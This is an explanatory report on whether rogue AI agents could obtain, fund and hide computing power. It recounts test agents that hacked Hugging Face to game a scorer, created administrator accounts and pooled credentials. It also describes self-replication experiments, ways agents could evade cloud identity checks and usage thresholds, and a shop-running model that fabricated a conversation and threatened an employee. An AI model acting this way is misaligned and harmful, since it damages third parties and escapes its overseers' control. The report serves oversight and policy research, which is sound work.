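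80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic's usual way of starting long cloud jobs might have let an agent set up enough unmonitored computing power to run about one copy of a leading model. Rein did not expect such a deployment to last long. It would have to take many actions to achieve anything, and he estimated that Anthropic would catch it within a few days, or weeks at most. METR concluded that small deployments were plausible at all four companies, but that a large one could not stay hidden from an active investigation or withstand a determined effort to shut it down.

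The Hugging Face case is an imperfect but informative test of these judgements. OpenAI had launched the agents itself, and nobody has reported that they started further copies. Rein's estimate was about Anthropic, and OpenAI was not running its monitors of agents' reasoning on these tests. A team saw the first message board about two weeks after it appeared on 12 May, but the board lasted 54 days, until responders took Artifactory offline on 5 July. Detection was therefore about as quick as Rein expected, but the activity survived much longer.

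METR's reassurance depends on active investigation, which was missing here. OpenAI's first two inquiries ended with advice to carry on and with a repaired server. The company did not investigate seriously until 19 July, and it began stopping the tests that day. Similar incidents have happened at other companies. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta both reported in the following weeks that their own models had hacked real systems during testing.

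### Unexplained computing use as an indicator

A rogue deployment inside an AI company needs the company's computing power. For each job, the company can record which account started it, which chips it used and how long it ran, then compare these records with the work that employees say they requested. A job that nobody can explain is a sign of a rogue deployment. This check is useful because the company doesn't need to understand what an agent is trying to do.

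Total usage is a poor guide to whether an unauthorised model is running. If a company had 100,000 accelerators and the model occupied eight of them (both numbers are invented), it would use 0.008 per cent of the total, too little to notice amid ordinary hourly variation. The company has to compare individual jobs instead.

Even then, the records may contain a plausible name. Agents often work with an employee's permissions, so a job that an agent started on its own would appear under that employee's account. Someone has to ask the employee, because the agent can't edit the employee's memory. Most of the unexplained jobs will be harmless, such as a forgotten experiment or a crashed program that keeps restarting, and false alarms could easily outnumber real cases by thousands to one, but asking takes only a short message.

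OpenAI's clean-up shows how hard it is to keep a complete inventory. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using the research model or its close relatives was shut down. Six days later, on 29 July, OpenAI found another version still running, with little traffic. It had missed this version even though it was searching for these models in the middle of an emergency. Nobody has suggested that this version was rogue.

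Accelerator records would probably not have exposed the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The agents were running in tests that OpenAI had scheduled, and OpenAI had allowed some of them to do a very large amount of reasoning, so heavy use was normal. The unexplained activity was in supporting systems such as Artifactory, which was receiving far more traffic than it could handle. On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the models had used for messages.

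Nobody at OpenAI had asked for the administrator accounts. Agents created the first two on the evening of 26 June, nine days before responders opened a security incident. Routinely checking new administrator accounts against staff requests might have exposed them the next morning. It would have produced few false alarms because companies create such accounts much less often than they start computing jobs. OpenAI is now extending its monitoring of access rights and network activity across its research systems.

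### The dispute over the word "rogue"

OpenAI describes the break-in as a by-product of the agents' attempts to solve their tests. On this view, "rogue" is misleading because it suggests an AI with ambitions of its own. There is good evidence for this view. OpenAI had set the agents a hacking test of 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that came up on the message board, so most of the agents there were stuck. METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could trick it into passing them. Forlini quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Carreira pointed out that the agent had run every destructive cloud command as a simulation.

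However, the assigned tasks don't fully explain the agents' behaviour. Transcripts that METR later read show that agents recognised the attack was unethical and outside their task, which contradicts a heading in Forlini's July article that said the AI did not know it was hacking. Most joined the attack anyway, though a few refused. Some risked failing their own tests to gather information for the others. OpenAI describes agents that stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to collect access and credentials for the group. That resembles the resource-seeking that Omohundro predicted, although the agents still seem to have wanted only a passing score.

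OpenAI left the agents' exact instructions out of its report (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Those instructions would help to settle how far the agents strayed.

The dispute makes little difference to an outside observer while an attack is happening. Hugging Face saw someone using stolen credentials and running commands on its servers, and it would have seen the same if the agents had been trying to escape from OpenAI for good or if a criminal had been directing them. Only OpenAI could have monitored the agents' reasoning, and it did not. "Rogue" is a fair word for agents that do what their operators never authorised, as long as readers don't take it as a finding about the agents' motives.

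Motive matters more after the test ends. An agent that wants to pass the test then has no use for a stolen server, while one that wants independence would have to keep the server by renewing its credentials, keeping the account in good standing and eventually paying for it. Outside accounts that stay active long after the test would therefore be better evidence of an attempt at independence than anything Hugging Face saw in July.

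## Tests of whether AI agents can pay for their own servers

OpenAI could stop its agents in July because they ran on its own machines. A developer could not stop an agent this way if the agent rented a server and paid the bill itself. Researchers have tested most of the skills this would take. Agents have become good at setting up a model on somebody else's machine, but there is less evidence on whether they could pay for a machine, and it is less consistent.

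### RepliBench

The broadest test is RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in 2025. It contains 20 families of related tasks in four groups:

- **Obtaining resources.** The agent has to get money and computing power, for example by passing the identity check for a financial account or buying a server from a cloud provider.
- **Obtaining weights.** The agent has to copy a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model, out of the place where its developer keeps them.
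- **Replicating onto computers.** It has to install a working copy on a new machine.
- **Persisting.** It has to keep that copy running when somebody might shut it down.

The best model in the original study, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 task families. The measure was "pass@10", which gives the model ten attempts and counts one success as a pass. This is generous, because a model that succeeds on only 7 per cent of attempts has a 52 per cent chance of at least one success in ten (1 − 0.93¹⁰). Outside the test, failed attempts would also leave records. For a payment firm, nine rejected applications from similar-looking customers would be a better warning sign than the tenth that got through.

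AISI has since run part of the benchmark on newer models. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations, and two models exceeded 60 per cent by the summer of 2025. Those scores are more than a year old, so they are weak evidence of the limits of current models.

In the third quarter of 2025, the five top models did best in the resources group, which covers obtaining computing power and money, and struggled to install copies and keep them running. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), however, describes the original study as showing that models could start cloud servers but had particular trouble with identity verification. Both findings can be true, because identity checks are only one part of the resources group and a model could fail them while still doing well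 on the group overall. The later models may also have improved.

An AI agent can start a server by issuing the right commands, but identity checks are harder because they may require a passport and a live face to match it. Payment is also hard because a bank or card company usually checks a customer's identity before opening an account.

RepliBench uses simplified versions of real tasks and mostly tests them separately. A real agent would have to complete them in sequence without anyone noticing. An agent with a 60 per cent chance of passing each of four stages would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time, if the chances were independent. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* points out that even a perfect score would not show that a model could copy itself in the real world or would try to. AISI had seen no model spontaneously attempt to copy itself.

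### Palisade's self-replication experiment

In May 2026, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, tested several of these stages together. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* describes more than 1,000 runs in which an agent had to break into another machine and install a working AI model there, along with the software that lets the model act as an agent. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

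Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs, or 6 per cent. Opus 4.5, released six months later, succeeded in 16 per cent, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 29 of 36 runs, or 81 per cent. The success rate of OpenAI's models rose from zero with GPT-5 to 33 per cent with GPT-5.4. These rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task, which GPT-5.4 did more than half the time.

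The rise came almost entirely from improvement at moving and starting the model, the stage where AISI had found models weak in 2025, rather than from better hacking. Opus 4 already gained full control of the target machine in every run, but it copied the weights across in only 8 and got them working in 2. Opus 4.6 gained control in 35 runs and copied the weights in all 35.

Palisade had the Claude and GPT models install Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, rather than copy themselves, because their own weights stay on their developers' servers. The 81 per cent therefore measures how well Opus 4.6 could set up a different, weaker model on a machine it had broken into.

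A smaller open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, did copy itself. Palisade started it on a server in Canada with a single instruction. It broke into a machine in the United States and installed a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the Finnish copy then reached a fourth machine in India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. Palisade then ended the experiment, although the last copy could have continued.

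Palisade had made the targets easy to attack. Each had one simple, deliberate flaw and none of the defences a company would normally add, and each stored the login details that the agent needed. Palisade had also told the agent which machine to attack. Outside the test, the agent would have to find a vulnerable server with suitable accelerators, which Palisade thinks is probably the main bottleneck. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, outside experts said they worried more about criminals using such agents than about AI getting out of control by itself.

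The agents in the experiment also opened no accounts and paid no bills. Palisade had rented the four machines from three providers, so the experiment is evidence about what an agent could do once it had a server.

The break-ins left traces, including network scans, unusual accelerator use and the transfer of about 119 gigabytes of weights. But AI companies routinely move large models between servers, and the agents used several transfer methods, so monitoring for any single pattern would miss some of them. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while Palisade cites a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. Some agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine, which would have looked like an ordinary download to Hugging Face.

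Renting a server would leave even less evidence than hacking one. There would be no scan and no victim, and downloading a model onto a newly rented server is an intended use of the service.

### Wallets that need no identity check

An agent can avoid banks by using cryptocurrency. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that anyone who can run the software can create a wallet, and whoever holds its secret key controls it. The paper calls an agent "self-sovereign" if it could earn money, buy its own computing power and keep running after its creator had lost interest.

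Most financial checks apply when people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money. US guidance from 2013 classifies businesses that make these exchanges as money transmitters, but not people who only hold and spend coins. Allen and colleagues conclude that an agent with its own keys would not trigger these checks when paying other wallets directly. Banks would have no transaction to report if the agent earned cryptocurrency and spent it on servers.

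Qu and colleagues name two companies, OpenRouter and AI/ML API, that sell access to AI models and accept cryptocurrency, and describe a growing number of cloud services that also accept it. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024 in which agents hold their own wallets, issue digital tokens to fund their running costs and create successor agents. On such systems, an agent can generate the keys to its wallet inside a sealed part of a computer chip, so that even the person who deployed it cannot take the wallet back.

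Spore.fun's agents are authorised, so they are not acquiring infrastructure in the sense used here. But they make unauthorised acquisition harder to detect, because a rental market that flagged every wallet controlled by software would mostly find projects like this one. AISI's survey of more than 1,000 public finance tools for AI agents also suggests that detection is getting harder. By July 2025, tools that could carry out transactions, not just read financial data, made up a growing share of new releases.

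Allen and colleagues, who belong to or work with the academic research group Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), warn about "Unstoppable Autonomous Agents", which nobody can shut down. A person might release one deliberately, or a working agent might escape and copy itself. They ask how anyone could detect and stop such an agent on a network where no single party has the authority to intervene, but they don't answer the question. Ari Juels, one of the editors of their survey, had already called for research on safer ways to give agents wallets in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*.

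The survey describes copying themselves onto outside infrastructure as currently "out of reach" for AI agents, citing RepliBench's 2025 results. Palisade's experiment has weakened that judgement, although its agents gained access to outside machines by hacking them rather than paying for them.

An agent operating covertly or independently could also have its cryptocurrency frozen. Most automated payment systems use stablecoins, tokens tied to the US dollar, because their value is predictable. Circle and Tether, the companies that issue the two largest stablecoins, can freeze tokens and have done so to enforce sanctions. But someone would first have to tell them which wallet to freeze, since a wallet address does not reveal whether its owner is a person or a program.

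### Stealing access to models

An agent can avoid paying by using another customer's account. *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (Markovic, 2026) describes how Perplexity's attacker tried to do this on Bedrock, Amazon's model service, in the autumn of 2026.

The attacker opened a few disposable accounts in late October and explored quietly. On 2 November, the agent began probing at scale, sending about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. It sent about 22,000 more in two bursts the next day. Over 14 hours, it also guessed the names of more than 3,300 secret files in Perplexity's cloud storage, and Amazon's audit log recorded every failed attempt. To avoid blocks, the attacker rotated through more than 40 email accounts and about 290 network addresses.

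Perplexity's agent platform flagged the probing in the company's logs and alerted the security team. While the attack was still under way, the team found the attacker's server, where more than 10,000 files were open to the public. The files showed that the operation ran on Cairn, a free security-testing tool whose agents pursue a goal set by a human operator. One agent created 276 follow-up tasks for itself in 19.5 hours. A person had chosen the goal, so this was a crime committed with AI rather than a loss of control.

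The files also showed that the agent had broken into two other companies, which Perplexity then notified. At the first, it found a customer's login token in the version history of some software. Somebody had deleted the token from the current version, but it still worked, and the agent used it to take administrator control of the customer's workspace.

Perplexity had tens of thousands of strange requests to notice, but an intruder with a valid token doesn't need to guess. If an agent obtained a working Bedrock credential in this way, the customer could detect it more easily than Amazon, because the customer could check whether its own staff or products had made the requests. But a large customer might not notice an extra $75 a day, which was Bollinger and colleagues' estimate for a very active agent.

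However, stolen access is a poor basis for lasting independence, because the customer can cancel the credential at any time and Amazon still controls the model. To avoid depending on either, an agent would need to run an open-weight model on its own machine.

### What a month of computing costs

Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the model that Opus 4.6 installed in Palisade's experiment, runs on two Nvidia H100 accelerators. Running it for a month, or about 730 hours, would take about 1,460 accelerator-hours. A larger open-weight model, such as the 480-billion-parameter model that helped train ROME, would fit in compressed form on a server with eight H100s and take about 5,840 accelerator-hours a month.

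Prices for renting an H100 vary widely. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) reports a range of about $2 to $12 an hour, and a median near $3.39 on one widely used price list. The article appears on the website of Akash, a rental market that accepts cryptocurrency and advertises H100s at $2.73 an hour. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that AWS charges $47.757 an hour for a prepaid server with eight H100s. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı) reports a median of $1.60 an hour across 75 providers for a group of chips that includes the H100 and cheaper models.

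| Price used | Per accelerator-hour | Two for a month | Eight for a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median for the H100 and similar or cheaper chips | $1.60 | $2,336 | $9,344 |
| Akash | $2.73 | $3,986 | $15,943 |
| Median for the H100 | $3.39 | $4,949 | $19,798 |
| AWS, prepaid server of eight | $5.97 | – | $34,863 |

At Akash's price, the two accelerators cost about $131 a day. The $5,000 that METR gave Opus 4.7 for its money-making test would have covered 38 days. An agent given a budget of that size could run a copy of a capable model for more than a month without earning anything or opening a bank account.

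A payment firm would see a customer spending around $900 a week on computing, as thousands of small software companies do. The rental market would see one account, one large download on the first day and a server running day and night. A new chatbot company or a university project would look the same. If the customer paid in cryptocurrency, the market might have a wallet address instead of a name, but it could use the public ledger to look up where the coins came from. Coins from a known theft would be a strong reason to investigate, but a day-old wallet would be only a weak one.

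The payments could also link an agent's copies. Qu and colleagues describe two simple ways for an agent to fund its copies. If all of them share one wallet, a single address pays for every server, and a stablecoin issuer could freeze the whole group's money at once. If each copy has its own wallet, the group is harder to stop, but the first agent still has to send each new copy starting money. The ledger would then show one wallet paying a series of new wallets, each of which rented a similar server. A company that gives every project its own budget could produce the same pattern, so the pattern would justify little more than asking the customer about it.

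### Is payment a barrier or a delay?

The argument that payment is the main remaining barrier is based on agents' poor record of earning money. Qu and colleagues write that an agent's expected income must cover the cost of running the model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. They cite the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance projects, in which a leading agent completed only 2.5 per cent of the work to a professional standard. Opus 4.7 earned nothing in METR's four runs. AISI found that models were best at obtaining computing power and money, but this does not contradict the other results, because AISI used simplified tasks that are much easier than finding a paying customer.

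Qu and colleagues nevertheless think that the need to pay for servers is only a temporary barrier. They argue that an agent needs to make a profit at only one kind of work, and that it can save money in good periods to survive bad ones. They mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly $870 a month. That would cover less than a quarter of the cost of two H100s on Akash. But Qwen3.6-27B, the model that completed Palisade's chain, needs only one A100, an older accelerator that costs $730 to $1,460 a month at Palisade's price of $1 to $2 an hour.

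The blog example is weak evidence because it comes from one person's LinkedIn post about a single week, but it does show that the gap is small for small models. The gap will probably shrink further as models that fit on one accelerator improve, even if rental prices don't fall. According to Sarı, the median price of newer chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026.

An agent could also spend its employer's money or use a stolen account, and METR's and AISI's tests do not measure how often that would work against real companies. Payment therefore looks like a serious obstacle for an agent that starts with no money and does not steal, but it is a much smaller one for agents that already have a budget, which businesses are now deploying.

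A delay could still be valuable. Qu and colleagues argue that central control by cloud providers and governments would affect the "prevalence, not existence" of independent agents, because an agent can always move to another provider. But by their own reasoning, a group of copies survives only if it starts new copies faster than others shut them down. If providers closed unauthorised accounts after 10 days on average, each copy would have about 10 days to find the money for a replacement and get that replacement through any identity check. If the accounts lasted 100 days, even an agent that earned very little might manage it.

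## Identity checks on cloud customers

The provider an agent chooses mostly determines how convincing an identity it would need to rent a server. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) pointed out that US law did not require cloud providers to verify customers before renting them advanced AI chips. The Commerce Department proposed such a requirement in January 2024. Nearly three years later, the requirement still appears to be only a proposal, although the department has since restricted what data centres may rent to Chinese companies.

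### Egan and Heim's proposal

Egan and Heim wanted know-your-customer (KYC) checks on anyone renting enough computing power to train a leading AI model. The government would learn from the checks who was training such models. The checks would also help stop Chinese military organisations from renting chips that export controls prevent them from buying.

Egan and Heim suggested that the duty begin at a threshold of roughly the computing power used to train OpenAI's GPT-4. Training that model cost an estimated $50 million. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can track each customer's total calculations without looking at the customer's data. A provider would get warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold, and would end the customer's access if they reached it without passing the checks. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because most customers use either far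 less than the threshold or clearly more.

Above the threshold, a provider might have to

- record the company's registration details and directors, and the name, date of birth, home address and identity number of each beneficial owner, and check them against government registries
- ask what the computing power is for and, where relevant, who is subletting it
- watch for use that does not fit the stated purpose, such as a pattern that looks like training from a customer who planned only to run finished models
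- report customers who match a "high-risk" profile, for example because the source of their money is unclear.

In a footnote, Egan and Heim consider an AI model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks computing power to copy itself. They want cloud providers to verify that every customer is a legitimate legal entity. This would stop an agent that can't sign up as a legal entity, but not one that uses a shell company or its employer's account. The proposal also leaves out computing power for running trained models, which is what an independent agent would mostly need.

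### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

The department's proposal of 29 January 2024 was partly meant to carry out a 2021 executive order on malicious hacking. That order required the department to make providers verify and record who was opening an account. As Egan and Heim noted, the order applied to all rentals of computing infrastructure, not only very large ones.

The proposal applies to American cloud providers and their foreign resellers. Each would run a "customer identification program" to collect know-your-customer (KYC) information, according to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024), a law firm's summary, says providers would have to verify the identity of foreign persons and find out whether they are using American data centres to train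 AI models. Another law firm's briefing, Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, says the proposal also covers proxy and domain-name services. Providers would need audits, and the government would have to approve their programmes in advance.

Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that providers would also have to report any transaction with a foreign person that could result in the training of a large AI model with abilities useful for malicious hacking. The duty applies if the provider knows of such a transaction or is aware of a high probability of one, and a provider that deliberately avoids finding out is treated as knowing. A provider would not have to report an agent that rented a server to run an existing open-weight model, because that involves no training.

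A presidential notice of March 2026, available on govinfo, still relies on the 2021 order behind the proposal's identity checks. It also records that in January 2025 a later order revoked the 2023 order behind the proposal's training reports. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy, lists the proposal as not enacted, and FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) shows no corresponding final rule. In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a separate draft AI rule on permits for exporting chips, as Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports.

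### Limits on renting chips to China

The US government has moved faster on the narrower problem of Chinese companies renting chips that they cannot import. Such rentals were lawful for years. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since January 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export.

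Congress has been working on two bills. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the act would let the bureau license remote access to controlled chips and penalise violations. It was still a bill in late June, when the advocacy group FDD Action endorsed it in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Cloud Security Act, which two congressmen introduced on 26 June, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Such reports would resemble the suspicious activity reports that banks are required to file.

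The Bureau of Industry and Security then issued a rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre that will supply a "significant" volume of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of chip speed, and notes that linked data centres count together. An earlier bureau rule put Nvidia's H200 among the chips below 21,000 TPP, so it would take more than 570 H200s to reach the threshold.

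Data centres must also investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. This is similar to a know-your-customer (KYC) duty, but it requires them to find out whether a customer has a Chinese parent company, not whether a person is in charge of the account.

### What a provider can see

A cloud provider can learn a lot about its customers without reading their data. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) lists the records that providers keep for billing, security and maintenance. The table describes how an AI customer would probably appear in those records. These descriptions are inferred, since no provider has published a confirmed case.

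| Record | What an AI customer might look like | Who else looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, company details | A real person or company, or a good forgery | Every customer |
| Card, bank account or wallet | The employer's card, or a new wallet | Most businesses, or any newcomer |
| Login times, network addresses, device details | Commands at all hours and few visits to the website | Any company that automates its servers |
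| Number and type of accelerators, hours rented | One server that never stops | A chatbot start-up or a university laboratory |
| Volume of network traffic | One large download, then modest traffic | Anyone running an open-weight model |
| How hard the chips and memory are working (only some providers collect this) | The uneven load of a model answering requests | Anyone running a model for users |

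Providers do not normally see the customer's code or data, or which model is running. Some sell "confidential computing", which technically prevents them from looking. Providers can ask what a server is for, but Egan and Heim concede that the answer is hard to verify. Like other sellers, providers also cannot tell whether anyone authorised the order.

None of these records would reveal an AI customer behind a valid human identity. Login records come closest. People usually visit the website now and then to read an invoice or replace a card, so an account that went months without a visit would be slightly odd, but agents can use a browser too. The provider would learn more by phoning the named person on a number the agent did not supply. Someone whose identity had been stolen would deny renting the server, and an employer might discover that its agent had rented one nobody wanted. However,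 a person who was knowingly helping the agent would confirm the order.

### Splitting a job to stay under a threshold

Any threshold gives customers a reason to stay just below it. People have long split up bank deposits to avoid the reports US banks must file on transactions above $10,000, a practice called structuring. Seferis and Fist examine the equivalent for computing power. A developer could train a model in stages under different accounts, spread the training over several providers at once, or disguise it as other work, such as weather forecasting.

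They argue that providers could catch all three, on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers are able to train leading models.
- Providers can record the hardware, running time and network traffic of each job.
- Providers verify who their customers are.
- Providers share key facts about large jobs with each other or with a regulator.
- The developer wants to finish within about 18 months. If evasion stretches the training to three years or more, Seferis and Fist count that as a success, because the finished model would be out of date.

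Their method first sorts individual jobs. For each job, the provider measures the total number of operations, the operations per second and the speed of the connections between servers. A job that exceeds the limits on all three measures is classed as training, and one that exceeds only one or two is classed as possible training. They suggest a limit of 10²⁴ total operations, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ at which the 2023 executive order required developers to report a training run. The limit is low because it is meant to catch the pieces of a larger job.

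The provider then adds up a customer's possible training jobs that ran one after another, and does the same for those that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If a developer split a run of 10²⁶ operations into 50 equal jobs, each would have 2 × 10²⁴ operations and count as possible training, and together they would reach the reporting limit. An inspector would then look at the customer.

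The limit on speed catches developers who split their jobs into smaller pieces. At the limit of 10¹⁸ operations per second, or about 1,000 H100 accelerators at full speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes a little over three years. A developer who wants to finish sooner has to exceed the limit. Disguising a job with fake activity does not help much, because the calculations that training needs still have to run.

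Seferis and Fist argue for the method but did not test it on real or simulated jobs, so nobody knows how many evaders it would catch or how many harmless customers it would flag. They note that it could fail if training is spread over sites that hardly communicate. Researchers have already cut the communication about 500-fold, but only for models of up to a billion parameters on four servers.

The method's bigger weakness is that it starts from a single customer's identity. If a developer rents through five companies at five providers, someone must first discover that the same developer controls all five. That takes good ownership checks and shared records, and neither is fully in place. Seferis and Fist write that providers already have to verify identities, but this does not match Egan and Heim's account of US law, and the 2024 proposal is unfinished. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that sharing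 is only partial. Egan and Heim add that antitrust law may restrict it, since the providers are competitors. One remedy they mention is private set intersection, which lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists.

Adding up jobs would do little to detect an agent that had copied itself. Copies that each run a finished model have no training updates to exchange, so there could be little traffic between them. Fifty copies on servers with eight H100s each would use 400 accelerators, still well below 10¹⁸ operations per second. False alarms are also considered tolerable under this method because only a few companies can afford to train a leading model. Far more customers rent one or two servers, too many to inspect.

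### How Reuters found Shenzhen University's rental

A 2024 Reuters report, carried by VOA as *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI*, showed how an intermediary can conceal a cloud customer's identity. Reporters reviewed more than 50 tender documents in public Chinese databases and found at least 11 organisations that had sought restricted US technology or cloud services. According to a March 2024 tender document, Shenzhen University spent 200,000 yuan ($27,996) on an Amazon Web Services account with access to Nvidia A100 and H100 chips, which the US had banned from export to China. The university got the account through a company called Yunda Technology.

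The rental was legal at the time, and Amazon said it complied with all applicable US laws. Reuters does not report whether Amazon knew that the university was using the account. Amazon had no duty to find out and little commercial reason to do so.

Shenzhen University's purchase was small. ThePrint's version of the Reuters findings describes a second university that paid 196,000 yuan to use one server with eight Nvidia A100 chips for four months. Shenzhen University's money would have bought something similar, and an independent AI agent might start at about that scale.

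If Amazon had checked its customer's identity, it would presumably have found Yunda Technology, a company with a plausible reason to buy cloud services. Amazon could have discovered the university's involvement only by asking who was using the account. Egan and Heim's proposal includes this question for large customers, and the 2024 proposal would require foreign resellers to identify their customers, but both depend on the intermediary telling the truth.

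Reuters was able to report the university's purchase because there was a public tender document for it. An AI agent renting a server in secret would have no reason to publish one. Even with this unusually clear record, the news report came about five months after the tender document.

The November 2026 rule would not necessarily catch the same purchase today, because one server is far below its threshold. The rule is better suited to another tender that Reuters found, in which a Chinese research institute sought 500 servers with eight A100s each. An A100 rates about 5,000 TPP, so the 4,000 chips total roughly 20,000,000 TPP.

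### Objections and replies

Customers keep trade secrets on rented servers and would resist any rule that let providers look inside. Egan and Heim's checks avoid this problem because they need only identity papers and billing records, which the provider can collect without touching the customer's data. However, those records cannot show whether the customer is an AI. Seferis and Fist suggest that future chips could certify facts about a job without exposing its contents, and cite an estimate that building this in would take two to four years. This certification would still not identify who ordered the job.

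Cost is a harder problem. US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022 on complying with rules against financial crime. Egan and Heim expect their scheme to be cheap because its high threshold would limit it to a handful of customers at a few wealthy providers. The saving comes entirely from that threshold, so a government could not lower it to catch small rentals without raising the cost.

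Customers can also go abroad. Egan and Heim accept that if the US acted alone, people who value privacy might move to providers in less regulated countries. They recommend agreements with allies and, if those fail, a threat to withhold American chips. The November rule already uses chips as leverage, since it applies to data centres anywhere and to changes in how an owner uses chips after export. The department may also penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The US probably would not go to such lengths over single servers on the rental markets that accept cryptocurrency.

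Identity checks that cover only foreign customers would miss an American company's agent renting from an American provider. An agent that invents an identity could also avoid the checks by claiming to be American. The 2024 proposal could still help, because a provider can hardly tell which customers are foreign without checking something about all of them. How much it would help depends on whether the provider checks a document or only accepts a billing address.

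The rules could also go unenforced. US regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985.

Nearly all these thresholds are far too high to give early warning about AI agents, which is the most serious objection to them. The table shows how close a customer would come to each threshold by running eight H100s, enough to run a large open-weight model, at full speed for a month. It assumes 10¹⁵ operations per second for each chip and Akash's rental price, and it counts each H100 at 21,000 TPP, which is more than its actual rating.

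| Rule or proposal | Threshold | Eight H100s for a month |
|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's checks | About $50 million of computing | About $16,000, or 0.03% |
| Reports under the revoked 2023 order | 10²⁶ operations | 2 × 10²², or 0.02% |
| Seferis and Fist's limit for a single job | 10²⁴ operations | 2 × 10²², or 2% |
| November 2026 rule on remote access | 12,000,000 TPP for Chinese companies | Under 168,000, or 1.4% |

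The eight chips would need about four years to reach even 10²⁴ operations. Egan and Heim set their threshold high because monitoring every AI model would burden the industry and produce more information than anyone could use. But they suggest combining their scheme with the 2021 order, so that every customer would go through a light identity check and only the largest would face a full investigation.

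A light identity check on every customer would be the most useful of these measures against an agent that has escaped its developer. AI models had particular trouble with identity verification in the 2025 tests, and a check would at least force such an agent to forge, steal or borrow an identity. It would not stop an agent that rents servers through the account of the organization using it, because that organization has already passed the check.

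## Businesses in which an AI does the buying

Some companies have given an AI agent the use of their name, bank account and suppliers. The best-documented examples come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that says it tests AI agents by giving them "real tools and real money" (AP, 2026). Its agents have run vending machines, a gift shop and a café. The company authorised the buying, so none of it counts as infrastructure acquisition. But it shows what harmless purchases by an AI look like, and anyone looking for a harmful purchase would have to distinguish it from many like these.

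### Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in the spring of 2025. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and looked for suppliers. It was instructed not to order much more than the storeroom could hold, which was about 30 of each product.

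This first phase is weak evidence of what sellers notice, because no outside seller received an order from Claudius. Its email tool could not send real messages, and Andon Labs posed as the wholesaler without telling Claudius.

Claudius lost money. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube and others joined in, it bought many metal cubes and sold them at a loss. For a time it told customers to send payments to a Venmo account that did not exist. On 31 March it invented a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" at Andon Labs, where no one by that name worked. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*.

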